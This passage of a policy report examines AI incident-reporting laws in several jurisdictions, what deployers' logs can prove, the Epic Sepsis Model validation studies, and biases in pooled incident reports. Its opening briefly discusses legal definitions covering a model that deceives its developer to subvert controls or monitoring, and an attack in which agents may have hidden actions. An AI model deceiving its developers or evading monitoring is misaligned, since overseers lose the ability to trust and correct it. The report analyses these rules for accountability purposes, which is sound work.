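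Three of the definition's four branches require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face attack met all of these conditions. Nobody was hurt, and it is hard to say whether the agents hid anything or simply used every available means to finish the task. Arnold and Llerena also object that a developer often cannot know whether an incident shows deception or increased risk until someone has investigated, even though the report is supposed to prompt the investigation.

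The kinds of errors that schools, clinics and firms see will almost never qualify. A CV tool that ranks disabled applicants lower causes no bodily injury, and a recruiter cannot tell whether a model deceived its developer. California's SB 53 does require the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from members of the public as well as from developers, so a hospital could file a report after a death. But it would have to explain why the event qualifies. Under two of the three harm branches, that means showing a loss of control over the model or unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), and the developer has the evidence for both.

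### China's rules for public services

Under China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. It must also act against users who use the service for illegal activities, keep records and report them. The Measures address accuracy elsewhere, but this reporting duty does not cover wrong answers that break no law.

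"Provider" is broader under the Measures than in the EU and includes an organisation that offers the public a service through someone else's model. A clinic with a public chatbot could be a provider and would then have to report what it found. If only its own staff used the model, the clinic would be exempt, because the Measures do not cover organisations that do not offer the service to the public. An essay grader used inside a school or a CV tool used inside a personnel department would usually be exempt too. The Measures also entitle users to complain to the authorities about a service that breaks the rules.

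### Colorado, South Korea and Vietnam

Colorado's SB 24-205 came closest of these laws to requiring deployers to report their own findings. As passed in 2024, it required deployers to notify the state attorney general within 90 days of discovering that their high-risk system had caused "algorithmic discrimination". Most deployers also had to review each system for such discrimination at least once a year and keep its impact assessments for at least three years after they last used the system. A developer that received a credible report of such discrimination from a deployer had to warn the attorney general and every other deployer it knew of.

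Colorado has since changed the law, so the 2024 text is of interest as a design rather than as a guide to current duties. It would have filled two gaps in the EU rules. A private firm using a CV tool would have had to compare how the tool treated different groups, which no provision of the AI Act clearly requires, and other firms would have heard about what it found. But the trigger for notice was narrow, so a grader that marked every pupil's work badly, regardless of background, would have produced no notice.

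South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, regulates "AI business operators", meaning companies that develop AI or offer products and services that use it. Operators of "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care and hiring, must manage risks, arrange human oversight and keep documents showing they have done so. A firm that only buys a CV tool for its own recruiters is probably a "user" under the Act, with none of these duties. The Act has no general requirement to report failures of high-impact systems. The science ministry can investigate after a complaint and might obtain a deployer's records that way, much as a rejected applicant's complaint might start an inquiry in the EU.

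Under Vietnam's AI law, in force since 1 March 2026, developers and providers must fix, suspend or withdraw a system after a serious incident, while deployers and users must record the incident, report it promptly and help resolve it. Article 26 of the EU Act does not contain this duty to record. Because Vietnam's duty applies only after a serious incident, it would not produce a count of ordinary errors. Health care and education systems that were already running when the law took effect have 18 months to comply, so Vietnamese schools and clinics have had little time to show whether the law works.

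### Medical AI in the United States and Britain

Health regulators have asked more directly how AI performs in use. In September 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requested public comment on measuring AI-enabled medical devices in real-world conditions. It asked which performance measures and data sources people used, what change in performance should trigger a response, and how clinicians' interaction with a device affected the results. Only hospitals can answer several of these questions. For example, a manufacturer can see that its deterioration alert is firing more often than last year, but it needs patients' records to learn whether more patients are deteriorating.

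The request set no regulatory expectations and gave hospitals no new duties. Older US rules already require hospitals to report certain deaths and serious injuries involving devices, but those rules would not cover a gradual loss of accuracy that leads to no identifiable injury.

Britain's post-market surveillance regulations for medical devices, which took effect in June 2025, also put the main burden on manufacturers. Clinicians may report a faulty device, including software, directly to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). In September 2025 the agency set up a National Commission to recommend a new framework for AI in health care. Its topics include how to keep AI safe after deployment and how to divide responsibility between manufacturers and the organisations that use their products. Any role for the clinic's own monitoring would fall under the second topic.

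| Rules | Who must report | What triggers a report | Direct route for a deployer's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Provider and deployer | Serious incident, or a risk in normal use | Mandatory notice to the authority |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Model provider | Serious incident | Limited complaint channels and a whistleblower tool |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | Voluntary report, as a member of the public |
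| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | No duty on deployers |
| China, 2023 Measures | Provider of a public service | Illegal content or illegal use | Complaint by a user |
| Colorado, 2024 text | Deployer and developer | Algorithmic discrimination | Mandatory notice to the attorney general |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Nobody, for failures of high-impact systems in general | None | Complaint that may lead to an investigation |
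| Vietnam, AI law | Developer, provider, deployer and user, by role | Serious incident | Duty to record the incident and give notice |
| US, medical devices | Manufacturer and hospital | Certain deaths, injuries and, for manufacturers, malfunctions | Mandatory for some deaths, otherwise voluntary |
| Britain, medical devices | Manufacturer | Serious incident | Voluntary report to the MHRA |

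## What do schools, clinics and firms record, and can it show that a system is failing?

A legal channel for reporting to an authority achieves little if the deployer has no useful records to send. To tell whether a system is failing, an investigator would want to know the input, output, model version, time and user for each use, along with any override, any complaint and the outcome. Software can record the first five automatically. Records of overrides, complaints and outcomes depend largely on people, who may enter them in a different system, under a different reference number, or not at all.

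### The record, field by field

The table shows who would plausibly hold each field in the three running examples, assuming that the provider hosts the software.

| Field | School's essay grader | Clinic's deterioration alert | Firm's CV tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Provider and school have the essay | Provider has the measurements it received, clinic has the full chart | Both have the CV, only the provider has the text its software extracted |
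| Output | Provider has the proposed mark, school may keep only the final one | Provider has every score, clinic may keep only the alerts | Provider has the ranking, firm has it if someone saved it |
| Model version | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Time | Provider | Both | Provider |
| User | Provider, perhaps only as "the school" | Clinic, through its staff rota | Provider, if each recruiter has a login |
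| Override | Provider, if the teacher changes the mark inside the software | Clinic, often without a reason | Often nobody, because the recruiter just leaves a file unopened |
| Complaint | School office | Clinic's complaints or incident file | Personnel department |
| Outcome | School has appeals and later results, nobody has the correct mark | Clinic has transfers and deaths, nobody knows what would have happened without the alert | Firm has the performance of people it hired, nobody has it for the rest |

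The CV a firm keeps on file may differ from the text its recruitment software scored. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) divides AI-assisted recruitment into five stages. The software extracts structured text from the CV, encodes it as numbers, scores the match with the job description and ranks the applicants, and then a recruiter decides. Extraction is difficult because CV layouts vary widely. If the software skips the second column of a two-column CV, the applicant gets a low score because the experience listed there was never read. An investigator with only the CV and the score could not distinguish this error from a harsh but valid assessment. The investigator could tell from the extracted text, but the firm probably does not have it.

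A log can record a system's version and still miss a change in the model it uses. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), written by two employees of the software company JFrog, proposes a log format for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. The format requires the name and version of the software around the model, but recording the model itself is optional. It has separate entries for the model requested and the model that ran. An essay grader that calls another company's language model is also software around a model, so it can stay at version 4.1 while the model changes. If marks for second-language pupils drop in March and the log records only "4.1", the school can't tell from it whether the model changed or this group of pupils was weaker.

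A low override rate is weak evidence that a system works, because people may leave its output unchanged without checking it. A teacher who confirms 30 proposed marks may have read all 30 essays and agreed, or may have clicked through them in four minutes. The time between opening an essay and confirming its mark would help distinguish these cases, if the software records it. In the firm, a recruiter who never opens the eleventh-ranked file has followed the ranking without confirming or rejecting anything.

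Complaints usually arrive by email or letter under a person's name, so someone has to find the matching essay or applicant number to connect a complaint with a particular output. This is harder if the school has sent the provider only pseudonymous numbers, which it may have done for good privacy reasons. Sidhu and colleagues add that deployers may be unable to adequately monitor what users give a model. For example, the odd marks that one teacher complains about may result from private marking instructions that a colleague pasted into the grader.

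### Why a complete log can still fail as evidence

A log may be unable to support the finding that an authority has to make, even if all the automatic fields are present and nobody has tampered with them. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) gives a formal account of why. A record can support a yes-or-no finding about particular events, such as whether a human was able to intervene, only if some procedure can produce the right answer from the record alone in every case within the finding's scope. No such procedure exists if two situations leave the same record but require different answers.

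The clinic's log does not show whether a human was able to intervene. On two nights it contains the same entries: score above the threshold at 03:11, page sent at 03:12, no response by 03:40. On the first night a nurse was free and ignored the page, while on the second the only nurse was resuscitating another patient.

Janssen concludes that to support a finding of this kind, a record must contain a "typing", which assigns the recorded events to the relevant legal categories, and the relation between events on which the answer depends, such as who had authority at that moment or where a piece of information came from. For the clinic, the record would have to identify the nurse as having authority to act on alerts and show that the nurse had a usable period in which to do so. A rota and a note of the other emergency might be enough.

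Janssen also describes a company with two AI agents. One is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal, and the other is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. Every action in the log is permitted. The company broke the rules if information from the documents reached the traders, but a list of separate actions cannot show whether it did. Similarly, a log entry for a file transfer does not show that protected data left the organisation unless it also records the type of data in the file and whether the recipient was outside. Janssen argues that Article 12 of the AI Act does not, on its face, require logs to record such data types or relationships, and that Article 14, on human oversight, is the stronger legal basis for expecting them.

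The central claim, that a question can't be answered from a record that lacks the fact the answer depends on, is close to true by definition. It is useful as a test to apply before an incident, while the deployer can still add a field. Janssen accepts that the criterion may be trivial if the records organisations keep already meet it, and plans an experiment to find out. Three panels of experts would try to resolve the same cases, one using plain logs, one using logs with links showing what was derived from what, and one using the full typed record. There are no results yet.

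Janssen claims only that these features are necessary. A record can have both and still be incomplete, selective or false. Cryptographic signatures don't solve this. As Kainan and Hershman explain, a valid signature shows that a known signer produced the record and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the signer included everything relevant or that the contents are true.

The criterion also excludes properties of a whole pattern of behaviour, including fairness and robustness, so it leaves out much of what a regulator would want to know about the essay grader. Whether a teacher could have corrected a particular mark is a question about individual events, but checking whether the grader marks second-language pupils too low means estimating a rate. That requires outcomes for many essays and information about which pupils wrote them, neither of which is in even a perfect log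 of proposed marks.

### What deployers do in practice

US hospitals have answered several national surveys about how they check the models they use. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models built into their electronic health records in 2023, according to MedTech Dive's report on a study in *Health Affairs*. Of these, 61% had evaluated the models' accuracy on their own data. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026) reports that only 44% had assessed them for bias, and that well-resourced health systems did far more checking than rural hospitals and hospitals in deprived areas.

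Adoption has since grown, reaching 71% in 2024 according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a brief from ASTP, the US government's health technology office. How many of these hospitals monitor their models after installation depends on the measure. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) cites a national sample in which 58.1% did so in 2024, most of them without continuous checks for drift. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* uses survey questions about what proportion of its predictive models a hospital had evaluated, and counts a hospital as evaluating only if it had evaluated most or all of them. By that measure, a hospital that closely monitors its sepsis alert but none of its five other models counts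 as not monitoring.

These answers come from the hospitals themselves, and a yes shows little about what they recorded. A hospital could answer yes if it compared alerts with patients' outcomes every month, or if it ran a single check that nobody wrote up. Manufacturers may not have told hospitals what to look for. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release.

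The tools are also changing faster than the surveys of how hospitals check them. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use, at 73%, was drafting clinical notes from recordings of consultations. A hospital can compare a deterioration alert with what later happened to the patient, but a drafted note has no such outcome, so someone has to check it against the recording, if the hospital still has one.

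*Predictive AI adoption climbs as hospitals tighten governance* reports that larger, urban and system-affiliated hospitals were more likely to evaluate models locally in 2024. A village school or a firm with 40 employees is more like a small rural hospital than a university medical centre, and it rarely has staff to analyse data. Schools and small firms therefore probably check their systems less often than hospitals do, but this is an inference from the hospital figures, which don't measure what employers do.

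A firm can sometimes set up logging with little work. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) studies an AI startup with about ten people in development and related roles, where Jarvers was the AI governance officer. The startup's products were not high-risk, but its leaders wanted to prepare for the AI Act. Two developers installed an open-source logging tool in about 32 person-hours over two working days. They hit a technical problem on the first day, and the chief technology officer allowed only one more day because a customer's deadline was close. The tool was useful at once because engineers, who had relied on customers' often incomplete descriptions of errors, could now trace what the system had done.

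The case is a limited guide for deployers. The startup developed its own products and had access to their code. A school that buys a grader cannot install such a tool inside it and would have to ask the provider for an export. The startup's log also identified the customer organisation, not the individual user. A similar log for an essay grader would show that someone at the school confirmed a mark, but not which teacher. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos treat this as a remaining gap for certain high-risk systems, and warn that closing it could conflict with data privacy. Most importantly, the 32 hours covered only logging what the software did. Collecting outcomes would take continuing work by customers.

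### Failures that people notice

Customers' reports matter because automatic monitors are better at finding some failures than others. For *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) collected hundreds of thousands of incidents from Microsoft's internal database, covering June 2020 to February 2024. People reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, as mentioned earlier, but only 13.7% of those in Microsoft's other cloud services. The automatic monitors for generative AI also raised more false alarms, at 11.0% compared with 3.8%.

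The paper offers two explanations. Nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and many of the monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. Such monitors can detect that a service has slowed down or stopped answering, but they are less able to recognise a wrong answer that arrives on time. Users often reported these "invalid inference" incidents, which made up 14.5% of the incidents that the researchers classified in detail.

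"People" here includes Microsoft's own engineers as well as its customers, so 38.3% is not the share that deployers found. It is also not a share of all failures, because the database omits wrong answers that neither a monitor nor a person noticed. An essay grader could give plausible but unfair marks for a year without generating an incident, so a regulator would also want outcomes for cases that nobody complained about.

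### Outcomes that arrive late

The clinic learns within hours or days whether a patient became critically ill. The firm may wait a year for a new employee's first full appraisal, and the school may wait two years for a pupil's next examination result. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) identifies this delay as a major obstacle to monitoring, because a model can deteriorate long before the outcomes that would show it are known. It suggests tracking an earlier outcome as a warning. For example, if a model predicts 30-day survival, a hospital could track how well it predicts five-day survival.

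For schools and firms, the equivalents would be a second examiner's mark within a week of the exam and a review at the end of a new employee's probation. Each is available sooner than the outcome that matters but is only partly related to it. A second examiner may share the grader's prejudice against unidiomatic English, and the second mark would then confirm the grader's error.

Some monitors don't need outcome data. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiology monitor that flags AI results when confidence in them is low, in time for the radiologist to take a second look. This can identify unusual cases quickly, but a system may be confidently wrong, and steady confidence does not show that accuracy has stayed the same.

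Delay also makes the version field more important. If the firm bought its CV tool in January and the provider updated it in June, the appraisals from the following January concern people the old version ranked. Without the version field, the firm could attribute the old version's rankings to the current one. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also have passed by the time the appraisals arrive.

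### Outcomes that exist only for some people

Some decisions prevent the outcome that would show whether they were right, so a firm can't learn it by waiting. Suppose 200 people apply for a job. The recruiters interview the ten whom the tool ranked highest and hire two, both of whom do well. The firm's success rate is 100%, but it is based on only two of the 200 applicants, and the firm can't observe how the other 198 would have done in the job.

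That result is weak evidence about the tool. If half of the 200 applicants would have done well, two people chosen at random would both succeed about 25% of the time. More hires would give a more reliable success rate for the people the firm selected, but would still leave out everyone it rejected. The tool could be excluding excellent disabled applicants every month, and the performance of the existing staff would look the same. The firm can detect this only by departing from the ranking, for instance by interviewing a few randomly chosen low-ranked applicants each month without telling the interviewers their rank. That takes recruiters' time and would produce useful evidence slowly.

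The firm can still compare how often the tool shortlists applicants from different groups, if it knows who belongs to them, because this doesn't require data on later performance. A large difference could be a sign of a problem, but it would not show whether the tool had misjudged the rejected applicants or whether the groups differed in relevant experience.

Appeals select cases in a similar way. Suppose pupils appeal against 12 of 300 marks and the school upholds nine appeals. Neither 75% (nine of 12) nor 3% (nine of 300) is the grader's error rate, because pupils appealed only against marks they thought were wrong, and some accepted bad marks. Pupils also have no reason to appeal against marks that are too high. Having examiners re-mark a random sample would avoid these problems, although the examiners would make some errors of their own.

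### Alerts that change the outcome they predict

A deterioration alert is meant to prompt treatment that prevents the predicted collapse, which would make the prediction wrong. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, point out that using a prognostic model may therefore invalidate its predictions, because its developers based them on patients whose care no model had influenced.

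Suppose the clinic's alert flags 100 patients, all of whom would become critically ill without treatment. Doctors treat them all and prevent critical illness in 40. Anyone who compares the alerts with what happened later will find 60 correct alerts and 40 apparent false alarms.

| | Without treatment | In the clinic's files |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and became critically ill | 100 | 60 |
| Flagged and did not | 0 | 40 |
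| Share of alerts that look correct | 100% | 60% |

The measured share of cases the alert catches changes too. Suppose the alert failed to flag another 25 patients who became critically ill. It then caught 100 of the 125 patients who were going to deteriorate, or 80%. But the files record only 85 patients who deteriorated, and the alert had flagged 60 of them, or 71%.

Better care makes the alert look less accurate. At a second clinic with the same alert and the same kinds of patients, doctors respond faster and save 70 of the 100, so only 30% of the alerts look correct. At a third clinic, nobody responds to the pages, all 100 patients become critically ill, and every alert looks correct. A regulator who ranked the three clinics' software by apparent accuracy would put the second clinic's last, even though it helped save the most patients.

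The 60 and 40 in the first clinic's files could also come from a clinic where treatment makes no difference and the alert really is wrong 40% of the time. The correct conclusions would then be opposite, even though the records are identical. Janssen describes this kind of failure for a single event, but here it affects a rate. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) calls the treatments that cause it "confounding medical interventions".

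Clinicians' responses can also make an alert look more accurate than it is. Researchers often identify sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, by searching medical records for orders for both antibiotics and a culture of blood or another body fluid. A doctor who receives a sepsis alert may order both as a precaution. The patient can then meet the definition of sepsis partly because of the alert, so the alert counts as correct.

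There are two partial remedies. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) recommends models that estimate what would happen to a patient under a specified treatment, ideally using data from randomised trials. Without a trial, analysts have to adjust for why doctors treated some patients and not others. To do that, they need records of the treatment, its timing and the patient's condition when the doctor decided, so a log of scores would again not be enough. A clinic could instead run the alert silently for a while, calculating scores without paging anyone. The alert would then not affect outcomes, but few hospitals would be willing to switch off an alert that staff already rely on.

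### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan Medicine

All of these difficulties appear in the history of the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert used in hospitals. Epic, a US company that sells electronic health record systems, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model used each patient's record to calculate a risk score. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

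In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. They looked back at 27,697 patients with 38,455 hospitalisations between 6 December 2018 and 20 October 2019 (dates from HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, or 7%. Compared with these cases, the model's scores had an AUC of 0.63.

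The researchers also calculated what would happen if the hospital sent an alert at a score of 6 or higher. The model would have flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18% of the total, and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. About one alert in eight would have been correct. To see how much the model added to ordinary care, the researchers checked which patients with sepsis had already received antibiotics promptly. Many had, and the model flagged only 183 who had not, or 7% of all those with sepsis.

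Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings. Part of the disagreement concerned what counts as sepsis and when it begins. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers told IHPI that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition, based on billing codes alone. The Michigan team considered that definition imprecise and of little clinical use. Two parties could therefore calculate different AUCs from the same scores for the same patients. More detailed logs would not have resolved this part of the dispute, because it concerned how to define the outcome.

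Later studies broadly supported the Michigan finding. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three studies of the original model, with a total cohort of 922,754, and calculated an AUC of 0.65. Results differed greatly between hospitals. In 2022 Epic released a second version of the model, which uses a different statistical method and lets each hospital adjust it to its own past patients.

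*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, including Michigan. The hospitals kept calculating the original model's scores in the background, so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases at each site, 13% to 26% of the new version's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the original's.

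The new version was clearly better, but its figures leave out some sepsis cases. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan this removed 30.1% of the sepsis cases. Counting those patients as missed lowers the share of sepsis cases that the model caught there from 60% to about 42%.

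The new version was also triggering the alerts during the study, which may have led doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics. The researchers acknowledge that this could have inflated the new version's accuracy. It could also have biased the comparison against the original, which ran silently. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version went live, which suggests that the effect was small. They would have preferred to test both models silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

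The result also depends on what the analyst counts. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. An analyst can check whether a patient who developed sepsis ever had a high score, or whether each score correctly predicted what would happen in the next few hours. Many researchers use the first method, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). For the new version at Michigan, Wong, Currey and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.82 by the first method and 0.75 by the second, with a four-hour prediction window. Two hospitals could therefore report different figures for equally good software.

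### What a regulator could have concluded

If a regulator had received the Michigan results in 2021, they would have justified an investigation. The results covered more than 2,500 cases of sepsis, too many for chance to explain the difference between 0.63 and the range that Epic reported. The regulator could have concluded that the model performed poorly for Michigan's patients under a clinically reasonable definition of sepsis. It could also have concluded that, at the threshold tested, the model would have missed most cases and produced many false alarms. The regulator could then have required Epic to explain its choice of outcome and asked other hospitals to repeat the analysis.

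The study could not show that the model had harmed anyone, because it measured how well the scores identified sepsis and did not compare similar patients treated with and without the alert. Doctors may have caught cases that the model missed. The study also did not show that Epic had misreported its own tests, since Epic and the researchers had measured different things.

A general finding that the model was defective would also have gone too far. In the 2026 study, the original version's AUC at one of the four health systems was 0.84, slightly above the top of the range Epic had reported. Michigan's records alone could not have shown how far its results applied to other hospitals.

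The regulator would have learned even less from the log alone, which could have shown only that 6,971 hospitalisations had scores above the threshold. Researchers needed patient charts and a definition of sepsis to establish that roughly 6,100 of those were false alarms and that the model had missed 1,709 cases of sepsis. Their study appeared 20 months after the last hospitalisation it covered. Four years later, in August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model, according to figures Epic gave Wong, Currey and colleagues.

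## What can be inferred from records pooled across many deployers?

Michigan Medicine could test the Epic Sepsis Model using only its own records because sepsis occurred in 2,552 of its hospitalisations. Most deployers have far fewer relevant cases, and a rare failure may never happen at a given school or clinic. Pooling records from many deployers solves that problem, but it doesn't reveal failures that nobody noticed or reported, and a larger pool can make a biased figure look more trustworthy.

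### Rare failures

Suppose a deterioration alert fails once in every 10,000 uses, and a clinic uses it 2,000 times a year. The clinic has only about an 18% chance of seeing any failure that year (1 − 0.9999^2000). Three hundred such clinics would use the alert 600,000 times and could expect 60 failures. The total would usually fall between about 45 and 75, so an authority that pooled their records could tell this alert from one that fails twice as often. It could also look for what the affected clinics have in common, such as a laboratory that reports a blood value in a different unit.

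A clinic that finds no failures can still estimate an upper bound on the failure rate. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n uses with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n (the "rule of three"). For the clinic, that is 3/2,000, or about one failure in 667 uses. This bound is 15 times the true rate, so a year without failures at one clinic is weak evidence that failures are rare. With no failures in 600,000 uses, the bound would be one in 200,000.

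The rule of three is an approximation, and the exact bound depends on how cautious the analyst is. Kolomiiets (2026), in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus*, combined aviation accident records from 128 sources and used software to merge records that seemed to describe the same event. A check of 60 randomly chosen merges out of 3,441 found no errors. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the error rate at 5%. Kolomiiets reports 6.0%, mainly because the calculation allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end of the interval instead of 5% at one end. Up to 205 of the merges could therefore be wrong.

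The rule also assumes that someone checked every use and that the uses are independent. A lack of complaints doesn't show that every use was checked. Uses at the same clinic aren't independent when a fault comes from the clinic's settings. If the alert fails wherever the laboratory uses a different unit, 2,000 uses at one clinic are closer to a single observation than to 2,000. Suppose 300 randomly chosen clinics are all free of the fault. Under the rule, up to 3/300, or 1%, of all clinics could still have it, however many times each of the 300 has used the alert.

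### From failures to reports

Authorities usually receive reports, not a checked count of failures. The expected number of reports is:

Expected reports = N × p × d × r

Here N is the number of uses, p the failure rate, d the chance that someone detects a failure, and r the chance that whoever detects it reports it. The table compares two invented systems.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
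| Uses (N) | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Failure rate (p) | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Failures (N × p) | 100 | 300 |
| Chance of detection (d) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance of reporting (r) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Expected reports | 30 | 6 |

System B fails three times as often as System A but produces a fifth as many reports, because its users report 2% of failures and System A's users report 30%. An authority that went by the number of reports would investigate System A, the safer system. More data of the same kind would make this worse, because the difference would look even less like chance. With ten times as many uses, the authority could expect 300 reports about A and 60 about B.

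Changes over time are just as easy to misread. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) examines how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when US users sought support. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Using surveys, traffic data and figures published by OpenAI, the researchers estimated that the number of bad conversations rose proportionally much less, from 2.4 million to 4 million. The total number of conversations in which users sought this support rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from about 60% to a third, although more people were affected.

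Those estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to every chatbot. After allowing for uncertainty, the researchers put only a 59% probability on their conclusion that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen. But the example shows that recorded incidents can rise sixfold while the failure rate falls. Press counts can also fail to track the pattern of events. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of only 0.123 between monthly press-based counts of autonomous-vehicle incidents and the collisions that companies had to report in California.

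### Who is missing from the pool

Pooled records are likely to leave out small or poor deployers, since these tend to check their systems less. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, note that many health care institutions lack the digital infrastructure and specialist staff to monitor AI. In a study co-written by staff of the monitoring platform's supplier, they ran two chest X-ray products on past images at two large NHS trusts. Even there, they could not analyse two of the three things they were monitoring at the second trust, because the platform kept its raw data for 30 days and they extracted it too late.

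If poor or badly staffed deployers also have more failures, a voluntary pool will understate the failure rate. They may well have more, because they have less time to check outputs and may serve people whom the provider's tests covered poorly. But nobody can confirm this from the pool alone.

Deployers that stop using a system disappear from later records. Suppose 100 schools use an essay grader equally often. It gets 2% of marks wrong at 80 of them and 10% at the other 20, so the overall error rate is 3.6%. The 20 schools stop using the grader over the summer. Next year's pooled rate is 2%, which looks like a large improvement even though the software has not changed. An authority could avoid this mistake by comparing only schools present in both years, and by asking the provider which customers had left and requesting those customers' last records.

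Some well-run deployers may be missing too. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database and classified only 24, or 5%, as detected by internal monitoring. The researchers point out that the database probably leaves out many problems that organisations found and fixed before anyone outside heard of them, so 5% is not the share of all failures that internal monitoring catches. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed failures of AI agents, has a related bias. Companies with mature disclosure programmes are more visible in it, so a company's long list of entries may reflect its openness as much as the danger of its agents.

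### Surges after publicity

The chance of reporting can change suddenly. Suppose teachers notice 100 bad marks a month and report 5% of them, so the authority receives five reports. If a newspaper then runs a story about unfair AI grading and teachers start to report 30%, the authority receives 30 reports a month, even though the grader is no worse than before. Teachers may also check marks more closely after reading the story, which raises the chance of detection. Researchers who study medical devices call this "stimulated reporting", and *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension* lists it among the weaknesses of the US database of device reports.

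Aviation has a similar pattern. Kolomiiets cites a study of US commercial flights in which past accidents helped predict the number of later voluntary reports, even after accounting for earlier reports. A serious accident apparently makes people more willing to report lesser events.

An authority can partly correct for publicity. It should first sort reports by when the failure happened, not when it was reported, because a news story also prompts people to report old failures. It can then adjust for a measure of public attention. Abraham and colleagues did this for deepfake incidents, using worldwide Google searches for the term, and also adjusted for how available the software was. The raw counts surged in 2023, but the adjusted series had already shifted in March 2022. The adjustment is valid only if the failures did not cause the attention. If a real run of bad marks caused the newspaper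 story, adjusting for the story would remove part of the evidence.

Investigators can still learn from the extra 25 reports, which describe real failures that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. But they can't treat the increase as evidence that the grader has become worse.

### Denominators and checks on detection

The most basic remedy is to collect denominators that match the question. Mengesha and colleagues recommend specifying who is at risk, what exposes them, what counts as an event and over what period. The school, for example, might ask what share of the essays by second-language pupils that the grader marked in June were marked at least one full grade too low. The denominator would then be the number of those pupils' essays marked that month, not the number of essays by all pupils.

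The authority must also decide what counts as one failure. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether the same fault at many deployments is one incident or many. One software error that affects 500 pupils could produce one report from the provider, 20 from schools or 500 from parents. If one source counts faults and another counts pupils, the sum of their figures is meaningless. Duplicate reports of the same bad mark add further error.

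Dividing the number of reports by the number of uses, N, corrects only for differences in use, even when N is known exactly. Systems A and B had the same number of uses, so A still looks five times worse after the division. To compare their failure rates, the authority has to assume that users of both systems detect and report the same share of failures, or measure the share for each system.

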